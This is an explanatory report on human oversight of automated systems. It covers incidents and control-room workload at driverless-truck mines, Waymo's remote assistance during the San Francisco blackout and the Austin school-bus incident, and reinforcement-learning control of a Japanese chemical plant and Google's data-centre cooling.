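The best-known safety figures come from BHP's Jimblebar mine in the Pilbara. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a review led from the University of Queensland, reports that haul-truck incidents there fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. It cites *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which analysed 998 incidents.

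Pascoe and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they compared the two kinds of truck directly. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about a tenth fewer. Both results can be right. A fleet with 1,600 incidents per million hours in its first year and 130 in a later one would have cut its rate by 92 per cent, but its average for the two years would be 865. If something like this happened at Jimblebar, much of the improvement came from learning to run the system, and less from replacing the drivers alone.

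A before-and-after comparison at one mine cannot establish whether driverless trucks made it safer, because roads, traffic rules, staff and reporting habits may also have changed over the four years, and there was no similar mine without driverless trucks to compare. Rio Tinto reports about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manual ones, but this is the company's own figure, and the sites may differ in other ways.

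Incident counts also understate the benefit of having nobody in the cab. In May 2018 a driverless truck slid down a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. This would count as one incident with or without a driver, but a driver could have died. Driverless trucks clearly protect the people who used to drive them, but the evidence that they protect everyone else who works on the same roads is weaker. The hazards have also changed. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most frequent hazard was drivers' awareness with manual trucks and the condition of the road with driverless ones.

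### What went wrong in 53 incidents

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also went through 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, describe the same set in more detail. The most common types were:

| What happened | Incidents |
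|---|---|
| A crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line | 18, of which 7 ended in a collision |
| A truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| Something went wrong while a person was driving the truck | 3 |

The summaries are a few lines long and omit how many hours the trucks drove. They are good evidence of how the system fails, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

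Several of the 18 cases involved the in-vehicle screen. In one, a water-cart driver saw a truck on the screen and wrongly judged that there was room to turn. In another, a light tower dazzled a driver at a junction at night, so he checked the map, misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from it. A third driver could not find the truck's permission line and was zooming out when the truck's headlights swung towards him. A fourth was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, outside his view of the road. The display is meant to help drivers foresee a truck's movements, but it can draw their eyes away from the truck at junctions, where they most need to look.

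Inattention does not explain every case. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through a junction less than ten metres in front of a turning driverless truck, which braked to a stop. The driver did not stop or report the incident, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recordings. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver saw the truck and trusted it to brake. This is a guess, since nobody quotes the driver, but it is more plausible than the driver not noticing a haul truck at that distance.

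Such trust is reasonable on a dry road but becomes dangerous when the surface is wet. If a truck travelling at 40 km/h takes a second to respond and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it stops in about 42 metres. If a wet surface halves the braking, the truck needs about 73 metres and would hit a driver who cuts in 50 metres ahead.

Water carts make some of these roads slippery. On one overwatered ramp, an empty truck travelling at 47 km/h lost grip at the rear and braked. It left its path, braked harder and slid into the roadside bank. The slide took nine seconds, too little time for a controller to notice, understand and act. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. An experienced driver might have seen the wet surface and slowed down beforehand, though Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than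 trucks with drivers.

In March 2019, after heavy rain, two driverless trucks travelling at 27 and 14 km/h collided at the Jimblebar mine. Mining Technology noted at the time that the state's 2015 code of practice gave little guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending operations in adverse weather. The regulator issued the mine an improvement notice, according to the transport news site Fully Loaded. A month earlier, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine had stopped when it lost its wireless connection, then reversed into a parked truck when the connection returned. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, a claim that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find hard to accept.

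The summaries stop in May 2021, and the Australian fleet has grown considerably since then. Newer official information is less specific. WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) says that mines report incidents involving light vehicles, haulage equipment and other mobile plant "too frequently", but this covers vehicles of every kind. In Chile, the union at BHP's Escondida copper mine warned of accidents less than a month after BHP announced it had finished automating 33 trucks in one part of the mine. According to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, one accident involved a driverless truck and a mechanical shovel, and BHP said nobody had been exposed to danger.

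### The water cart and the unmarked junction

One of the seven collisions happened at Jimblebar on a night shift in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes it.

A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket. The junction and loop were in the control system and had been released for use, but no sign or marker on the ground showed the junction, and nobody had told the drivers of crewed vehicles about it.

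A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's intended path, but he was not fully aware of that path. He took this for an ordinary stretch of road and expected the truck to continue straight. The truck turned in front of him at about 40 km/h. He tried to get out of the way, and the truck detected the cart, but neither could avoid the collision. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

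The controller's instruction and the truck's turn both matched the map, while the water-cart driver's expectation matched the actual road. The error came earlier, when someone released a road that existed only in the software, and the regulator accordingly blamed the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads. The mistake was in setting the system's limits, and people had time to catch it before the shift but almost none during it. A rule against releasing any road until someone in the pit had confirmed its signs would have helped more than a faster reaction from anyone involved.

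The boundary on a machine's map can also differ from the one marked on the ground. In May 2018 someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill rig, and the rig moved past a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers saw it coming and radioed the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. They had time to call because the rig was moving slowly, whereas the truck at Jimblebar was travelling at 11 metres per second.

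### Two trucks that drove off during boarding

In December 2019 two workers at another open pit were about to board two stationary driverless trucks when both trucks moved forward. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator at the time, gives the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and the two trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communications and could not restart by themselves. They sent two operators to drive them away manually.
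3. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate other vehicles in the area, removing them from the system.
4. As the operators reached the trucks, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its connection.
5. Each truck sounded its horn twice, the signal for moving forward, and resumed its last command.
6. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

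The trucks stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communications and the system, presumably, could no longer locate them. The trucks' own communications had never failed. Safety bubbles around the lost vehicles were holding the trucks in place, and deactivating the last of those vehicles removed the last bubble.

Both trucks were in exception mode, in which the brakes are on but the truck may move off as soon as the reason for stopping disappears. People should approach a truck only when it is in suspended mode. The two modes look the same apart from the truck's indicator lights, which the operators did not notice. This was an understandable mode error, since the trucks behaved as broken-down trucks would. The regulator also suspected that earlier communication faults had made people less wary.

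The people who deactivated the vehicles made a separate mistake by overriding a safety control that protected their colleagues. They thought they were cleaning up after a network failure. No one knew both that the bubbles were keeping the trucks stopped and that two people were climbing aboard.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, to make those states recognisable in the field, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. Training and clearer lights would help, but workers would still have to read the truck's mode correctly. A safer option would be a switch beside the ladder that disables the truck until the worker who used it releases it, because it would work even if everyone had misunderstood why the truck had stopped.

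Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use this case and an October 2018 collision to criticise the usual approach to risk analysis, in which analysts look for parts that might break. In the 2018 collision, a worker started a stopped truck and drove it into the path of another. The trucks collided because the one he was driving had not yet begun broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab alerted him to this. Every component worked in both cases. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts look for combinations of normal actions that are unsafe together. For example, they would consider what happens if someone deactivates a vehicle while a person is standing beside a truck.

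### Knowledge spread across the mine

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness describe one person's thinking. In these mines, nobody can reach all three levels alone because the necessary information is in different places.

| Person or machine | Information available | Information often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Its position and speed, and obstacles within range | How slippery the road ahead is |
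| Controller | The positions and assignments of the whole fleet | Road surface, dust, rain, missing signs |
| Builder | The mapped roads and the planned changes | Whether the ground matches the map |
| Water-cart driver | Which roads are wet and what the signs show | The trucks' next turns, except through the screen |
| Worker on foot | What the truck beside them is doing | Why it stopped and what would restart it |

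Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call this distributed situation awareness, and stress that people have to maintain it minute by minute. A controller relies on someone in the pit to report that a ramp is slippery before slowing the trucks on it. The controller, in turn, has to tell people in the pit about changes they cannot see. All the information needed to prevent the 2014 collision was available at the mine, but the information about the new junction had not reached the water-cart driver.

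Even a perfectly attentive controller would therefore not be enough, because a controller cannot tell from the screen that a ramp is wet and could not have seen the missing junction sign in 2014. The controller's workload still matters because most of this information passes through the control room.

### The controller's shift

*An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, includes an interview with a controller who looked after about 25 trucks on average, with one builder. The controller said that forty truck drivers used to think for themselves, but now the control room does the planning for all those trucks: "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". To stay below the 70 per cent workload used in estimating fan-out, the controller can spend only about 100 seconds an hour on each truck.

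However, much of the controllers' work comes from other people, and a fan-out estimate based only on the trucks would leave it out. Controllers answer radio calls, telephone calls and visitors. A caller in the pit cannot tell whether the controller is talking to someone else, or how long the last request will take. Map building needs long stretches of concentration, but routine requests to enter the site interrupt it. A network failure, a sliding truck and a breakdown can all occur during ordinary monitoring.

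Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at one mine about the work people still do there. This work included building the virtual mine, calling trucks in to load, and dealing with objects that trucks had registered as obstacles. Some of these jobs require checking current conditions in the real mine. For instance, when a truck fails to complete its assignment at a dump, a controller may have to tip it remotely, and must check the dump's signal lights first. Trucks have tipped on red lights both before and after automation.

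*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the controller's job. Over six years, Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian companies, informally interviewed more than 100 people, and worked as a controller for five months. She listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet. The controller had some part in 122 of them and was responsible for carrying out 52, while no other role was responsible for more than 17.

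Controllers who had worked with both kinds of fleet told her they had expected automation to make their lives easier, but it had increased their workload. They had to act on something every few minutes, often while doing something else. Companies also gave them other duties, such as manually reporting the shift's events, although the software could capture much of that data. Some controllers ran crewed and driverless trucks at the same time.

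In the on-site control rooms, it was not uncommon for a controller to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift. Often nobody was free to take over. A colleague who did cover had two workloads, so the controller tended to hurry back. Chirgwin also saw several controllers asleep at their desks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a shortage of controllers that leads to overwork and burnout, which make the shortage worse. The shortage also makes it harder to release anyone for training.

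Chirgwin's closeness to the job strengthens her research but may also bias it. She did not test whether tired controllers made more mistakes, and controllers of crewed fleets also said their workload was high. Her evidence still suggests that supervisors of automated fleets are not idle. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, warns in Evans's article that people who oversee automation can become complacent. In these control rooms, a controller is more likely to miss something because other work is competing for attention, as it was when participants missed gauge failures in the 1993 experiments.

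### Moving the control room to the city

Early control rooms were usually at the mine, but companies increasingly run them from cities. Rio Tinto's centre near Perth Airport coordinates trucks, trains and drills in the Pilbara from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Controllers can live at home instead of in a mining camp, and Chirgwin found that breaks seemed to improve at one city-based control centre. But most crews there still looked understaffed, and many controllers drove for over half an hour after a 12-hour shift, whereas the mining camp had been only a few minutes from work.

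A woman who had worked on one site's driverless system when it was new returned six years later and found that its control room had moved to the city. The move appeared to mean that controllers could no longer make some decisions themselves. In an emergency, this could delay stopping the fleet if a controller first had to find someone with the authority to do it.

Moving controllers off site makes only a limited difference, because many on-site controllers also sat in closed rooms and relied on screens and radio. But they could see when it was raining, and they might have eaten breakfast with the water-cart driver. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider this rapport important, especially for controllers with little experience of working in a pit. A driver who knows the controller may be more willing to report a soft patch of road by radio, and the controller may find it easier to judge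 how serious it is.

A mine could send some of this information to the system automatically. For example, if water carts recorded where and how heavily they sprayed, the system could slow the trucks on those stretches until the road dried. People in the pit would no longer have to interrupt a busy controller to report each watered ramp, but they would still have to report any rain, spills and missing signs that no machine had recorded.

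## Waymo robotaxis: remote staff who answer the car's questions

Waymo, a sister company of the drone operator Wing, carries paying passengers in several US cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. Unlike mine controllers, who keep track of their trucks throughout a shift, Waymo's remote staff look at a car only when it sends them a question. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) calls this help remote assistance and describes it as advice that the car's software can use or reject. This help depends on the car sending the right question and on someone being free to answer it.

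### What the car asks and what the agent sees

When cones at roadworks are arranged in an unusual pattern, a car may send a remote agent a question about which lane is closed. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can also rewind the video. A few seconds of earlier footage might show whether a truck ahead has parked or is waiting to turn.

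Agents can confirm a fact, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to take a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent guides a car across a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to make room for a truck on a narrow street. The software checks the advice against current sensor data. It also keeps trying to resolve the situation while it waits for a reply, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

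### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a wireless link, so any delay in the link is dangerous. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. In that half second, a car going 35 miles an hour would travel about 8 metres. The same delay hardly affects an agent answering a question about traffic cones, because the cones don't move.

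In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists cannot drive them remotely, and most of the others said much the same. The exception was Tesla, whose staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

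In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it describes a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is on the shoulder. By the date of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

The companies classify remote staff by who controls the wheels, which is a poor guide to who makes the decision. At Motional, another robotaxi company, a car that meets an unusual obstacle stops and sends its proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests another. The agent is therefore an approver who decides where the car will go, while the software still avoids collisions.

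If advice does not get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo sends roadside staff, and it can also let police officers or firefighters take the controls. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who took about 30 seconds to get into a stopped car, then nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. That is quick for one car, but it depends on Waymo answering promptly. Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced agents, handles such incidents.

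### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. Roughly half of the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The fleet has grown since. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports a later recall of 3,871 cars, which would be about 55 per agent if 70 were still on duty.

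These ratios are hard to interpret without the rate of requests, which Waymo does not disclose. As an illustration, if each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. With 3,000 active cars, each car could then send at most one request about every 21 minutes, and the agents would have no breaks between requests. If the agents were busy only 70 per cent of the time, the threshold used in estimating fan-out, the interval would be about 31 minutes. The real capacity may be lower because agents can answer only the types of question they are certified for.

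Now suppose something unusual happens in one city, and a thousand cars each send a question every five minutes. If each answer takes 60 seconds, the 200 requests a minute would occupy 200 agents. With only 70 agents, each car would get an answer about once every 14 minutes, spending 4 minutes driving, 9 in the queue and 1 being helped.

| Agents | Average wait before an agent responds | Cars standing still at any moment |
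|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9.3 minutes | 720 |
| 140 | 2.1 minutes | 440 |
| 200 | None, if requests arrive evenly | 200 |

The table assumes that cars stop when they send a question and that they cannot find the answer themselves. Even with 200 agents, a fifth of the fleet would be stopped in the road at any time, so adding staff has a limited effect. Halving the number of questions would reduce both the agents' workload and the disruption to traffic.

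Waymo argues that better software has greatly reduced requests per mile, so staffing need not grow in proportion to the fleet. This is plausible. Motional reports that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now, though this does not show how far the total number of requests has fallen.

Waymo's agents share a pool of requests, so breaks are easier to arrange than in a mine's control room. An agent can log out between requests, and the system sends the next one to someone else. Among other operators, Aurora has its specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

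### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked an agent to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and the checks had caused no trouble in smaller outages.

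According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5.55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

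Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which appears to confuse stops with cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, or about 4 per cent.

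*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5.28, and again at 5.55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called at 5.43 was still on hold ten minutes later. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a third car themselves. One city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes by a stalled car.

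Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The hotline was supposed to be the backup when remote assistance failed, but the same event overloaded both, a problem also seen in refinery safeguards that share valves and sensors.

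Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, because cars stuck at junctions were still obstacles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that the handling of the queue was a cause. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have helped the one in front of it. The same problem can affect any queue of machines that share a road.

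The hotline had been overloaded before the outage that Waymo called a "novel challenge", though the outage's scale may have been new. On 8 June 2025, during an emergency operation, dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. The problem was addressed only after the mayor sent a text message.

Most of the requests in the blackout had a single cause, as the alarms in a flood often do, and Waymo's main changes handle them together. An internal alert now sounds when requests about dark traffic signals surge. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. This turns some of the on-call work into limit-setting, since one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. However, one mistaken decision could affect every car in the region.

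As a further safeguard, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer robotaxis into service if the staff have too much to do. This works best if the company acts early, while the cars can still drive to a depot. California has adopted rules requiring companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

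### Why stopping can do harm

When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. A car that loses its connection, for example, might pull onto the shoulder and wait. Aurora says its trucks do something similar if a specialist fails to answer for any reason, so a missing reply should not make them unsafe.

Stopping in a traffic lane is much less satisfactory. It may be the safest choice for the passengers, but it shifts part of the risk to other people, such as a cyclist who has to swerve round the car or a patient waiting for an ambulance. A stationary robotaxi can wait ten minutes for an answer without danger to itself, but that delay may be too long for the patient.

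Smith has argued for four years that the standard defining levels of driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car must reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith suggests that level 3 is arguably the right label for a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. The distinction matters for staffing, because a company whose cars need prompt answers to get out of the way must have enough people in its control rooms to give them.

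Other drivers can get round one robotaxi stopped at a dark junction, but several together can block the junction. The cars behind them then stop as well and may send requests of their own. A company that tests stopping behaviour with one car at a time will not discover this.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) adds that a long line of them blocked a key connecting road. Some ran out of battery in the traffic and needed towing.

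Waymo was far from the only cause. The crowds were larger than expected, and many people had driven there. The complaint about blocked roads also came from Uber, a competitor. But remote agents cannot move a car once its battery is flat. People could have helped more by deciding beforehand how many cars to admit and how much charge each one needed.

The manual overrides for public safety workers, a last resort, may also have failed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cites reports that the overrides "did not work as designed". The letter does not establish how many cars this affected. Some officials want to keep robotaxis away from large events. Smith accepts that as a possible short-term measure but points out that hospital staff and night workers still have to travel.

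### The school bus in Austin

In the blackout, the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, an answer came while the car was still waiting, and it was wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on the morning of 12 January:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended.
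2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle did.
3. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same.

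Nobody was hurt. Austin's school district had been reporting similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars to address them. In this case, the car acted correctly until a person gave it wrong guidance.

A remote agent's answer can make the car less safe unless the car moves only when the software and the agent agree that it may. Suppose the software misjudges 3 school buses in 100 and agents misjudge 1 in 100. If the agent's answer is final, the car will wrongly pass 1 bus in 100. If either can keep the car waiting, it will wrongly pass a bus only when both are mistaken, which happens 3 times in 10,000 if their errors are independent, and more often if something like low sun misleads both. Under this second rule, the car will also sometimes wait for no reason.

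In Austin, the agent's answer seems to have settled the matter. Waymo says in its letter that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can detect a cyclist, but the Austin car had asked for help because it was uncertain about the bus. It therefore had little basis for overruling the answer "No", which removed its reason for waiting. If this is right, the ability to reject advice gives the least protection on the questions where the car most needs help.

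The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this account in March 2026. Markey's staff have suggested that the agent might have lacked a US driving licence, which looks like a weak explanation because the agent was in Michigan. They also suggested that the agent might have received outdated pictures. That looks weak too, because the bus was stationary with its signals on from before the question until after the answer, so pictures a second old would have shown the same thing. It is at least as likely that the agent read the scene hurriedly or carelessly. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which rewards quick answers, though nobody has shown that this affected the agent's answer.

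Waiting for a school bus that has already switched off its signals delays the car by a few seconds, but passing one that is still loading could kill a child. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moves, or have the car wait until its own sensors show that the stop arms have folded in. Either rule would add some delay, but only around school buses, which are a small part of the traffic.

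### What the companies told the Senate

All seven companies replied to Markey's questions, and none disclosed how often its staff intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats this as evidence that the cars may be less autonomous than the companies claim. It also compares the delays in transmission:

| Company | One-way delay reported |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
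| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no one has established such a threshold for remote assistance. The driving threshold is a poor guide because most of the companies do not let their staff drive. The difference between a 150- and a 250-millisecond delay matters very little if a person then needs several seconds to look at the scene, and even less if the request has spent ten minutes in a queue. Markey's question about the frequency of requests was more useful, because people outside the companies need that figure to estimate how many agents a fleet requires.

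Waymo replied that a raw count of requests would mislead people, because the car resolves most of them before an agent answers. It also called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility said the companies measure them differently, so their numbers would not be comparable. These are fair objections to ranking companies by requests per mile, but weaker objections to disclosing how long cars stand in traffic before someone helps them. Waymo already reports stops of two minutes or more to California and voluntarily released the blackout figures, but it claims confidentiality for the regular reports. San Francisco wants the state to publish that information so the city can plan for emergencies.

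In 2025 Waymo had the testing firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against the industry's best practice, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the guidance, and examined whether the staff were assisting the cars or driving them remotely. Such an audit is useful for checking training and procedures, but it is unlikely to show how the centre would cope with ten times its normal load. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

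Waymo's best argument is its crash record. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. They were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or worse, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures include the miles on which an agent gave the car bad advice, so any problems with remote assistance have not stopped the service as a whole from being much safer than human driving by this measure.

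However, a crash rate leaves out harm that occurs without a crash, such as the delayed ambulance and the illegally passed school bus. The overall rate also does not show how the service performs in rare emergencies, which may account for a tiny share of the miles.

### Closed freeways and questions nobody asks

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May. The department found that cars were still entering construction zones despite the corrections made since then.

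Remote assistance is poorly suited to keeping cars out of freeway construction zones. According to the earlier recall notice, a car might drive into one because it puts too much weight on avoiding other hazards or because it fails to recognise the zone. A car that does not recognise a closure is unlikely to ask about it, and the agents are not watching. A car that does ask may do so too late. At 65 miles an hour it travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so it would have to slow down well before the barrier to give an agent time to look and reply.

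The ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. They can see a closure that the software has missed and brake without waiting for a question from the car, but they must pay closer attention than the safety driver in Tempe did.

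## AI in direct control of a chemical plant and of data-centre cooling

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system has been setting two valves on its own since 2022, while operators watch and can switch it off. Google gave AI similar control over the cooling of several data centres in 2018.

The Yokkaichi system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores over time. Engineers design the score, which at a chemical plant might reward a steady liquid level and penalise steam use.

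### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The AI controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant at the time of the trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Conventional automation already ran most of the process, but it could not manage two valves that affected both the column's liquid level and how much waste heat the column could use instead of steam. A sudden change in weather could upset the balance. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted these valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

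Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It began working with the plant in August 2020, and the AI took over in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI on it, so its early mistakes did no damage.
2. They checked its decisions against past and live operating data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
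3. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The AI then set the valves itself, within fixed limits.

The fully automatic trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people only had to monitor it and that the product met its specifications. The plant's alarms stayed active throughout, as did the interlocks that block unsafe actions. An ENEOS Materials manager later said the AI was "never the only safety barrier", which is the idea behind independent protection.

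Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators evidently left it on, since the trial finished without a manual takeover.

The calls suggest that the operators were paying attention but that some did not feel free to stop the AI on their own authority, perhaps because that would have ended a trial their employer wanted to complete. A phone call does little harm when the valves need adjusting every 15 minutes, but in a faster process it could use up the time available to intervene.

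After a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the AI took over in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after it had run for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. Yokogawa also said the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. This seems inconsistent with the introduction of a new version in April, unless the two statements refer to different changes. If the controller needs retraining after each modification, staff will also need to test it again each time.

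By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years. It keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff hope to reduce that to about 2 per cent.

### How Google moved from advice to control

Google's first system, introduced in 2016, recommended cooling settings that operators checked and applied themselves. The operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), they also complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The later system acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so an operator who spent 30 seconds approving each action would spend 2.4 hours a day on approvals.

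In the 2018 system, each cycle works as follows:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures.
3. The AI discards actions it has little confidence in and those that would break safety limits set by the operators. It then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
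4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

The second check would catch an error that arose in the cloud or on the way to the data centre. It would be less useful against a faulty sensor if both checks relied on the same reading.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system also gives up control automatically if it violates a safety limit. Cooling then switches gradually to conventional rules to avoid sudden changes. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

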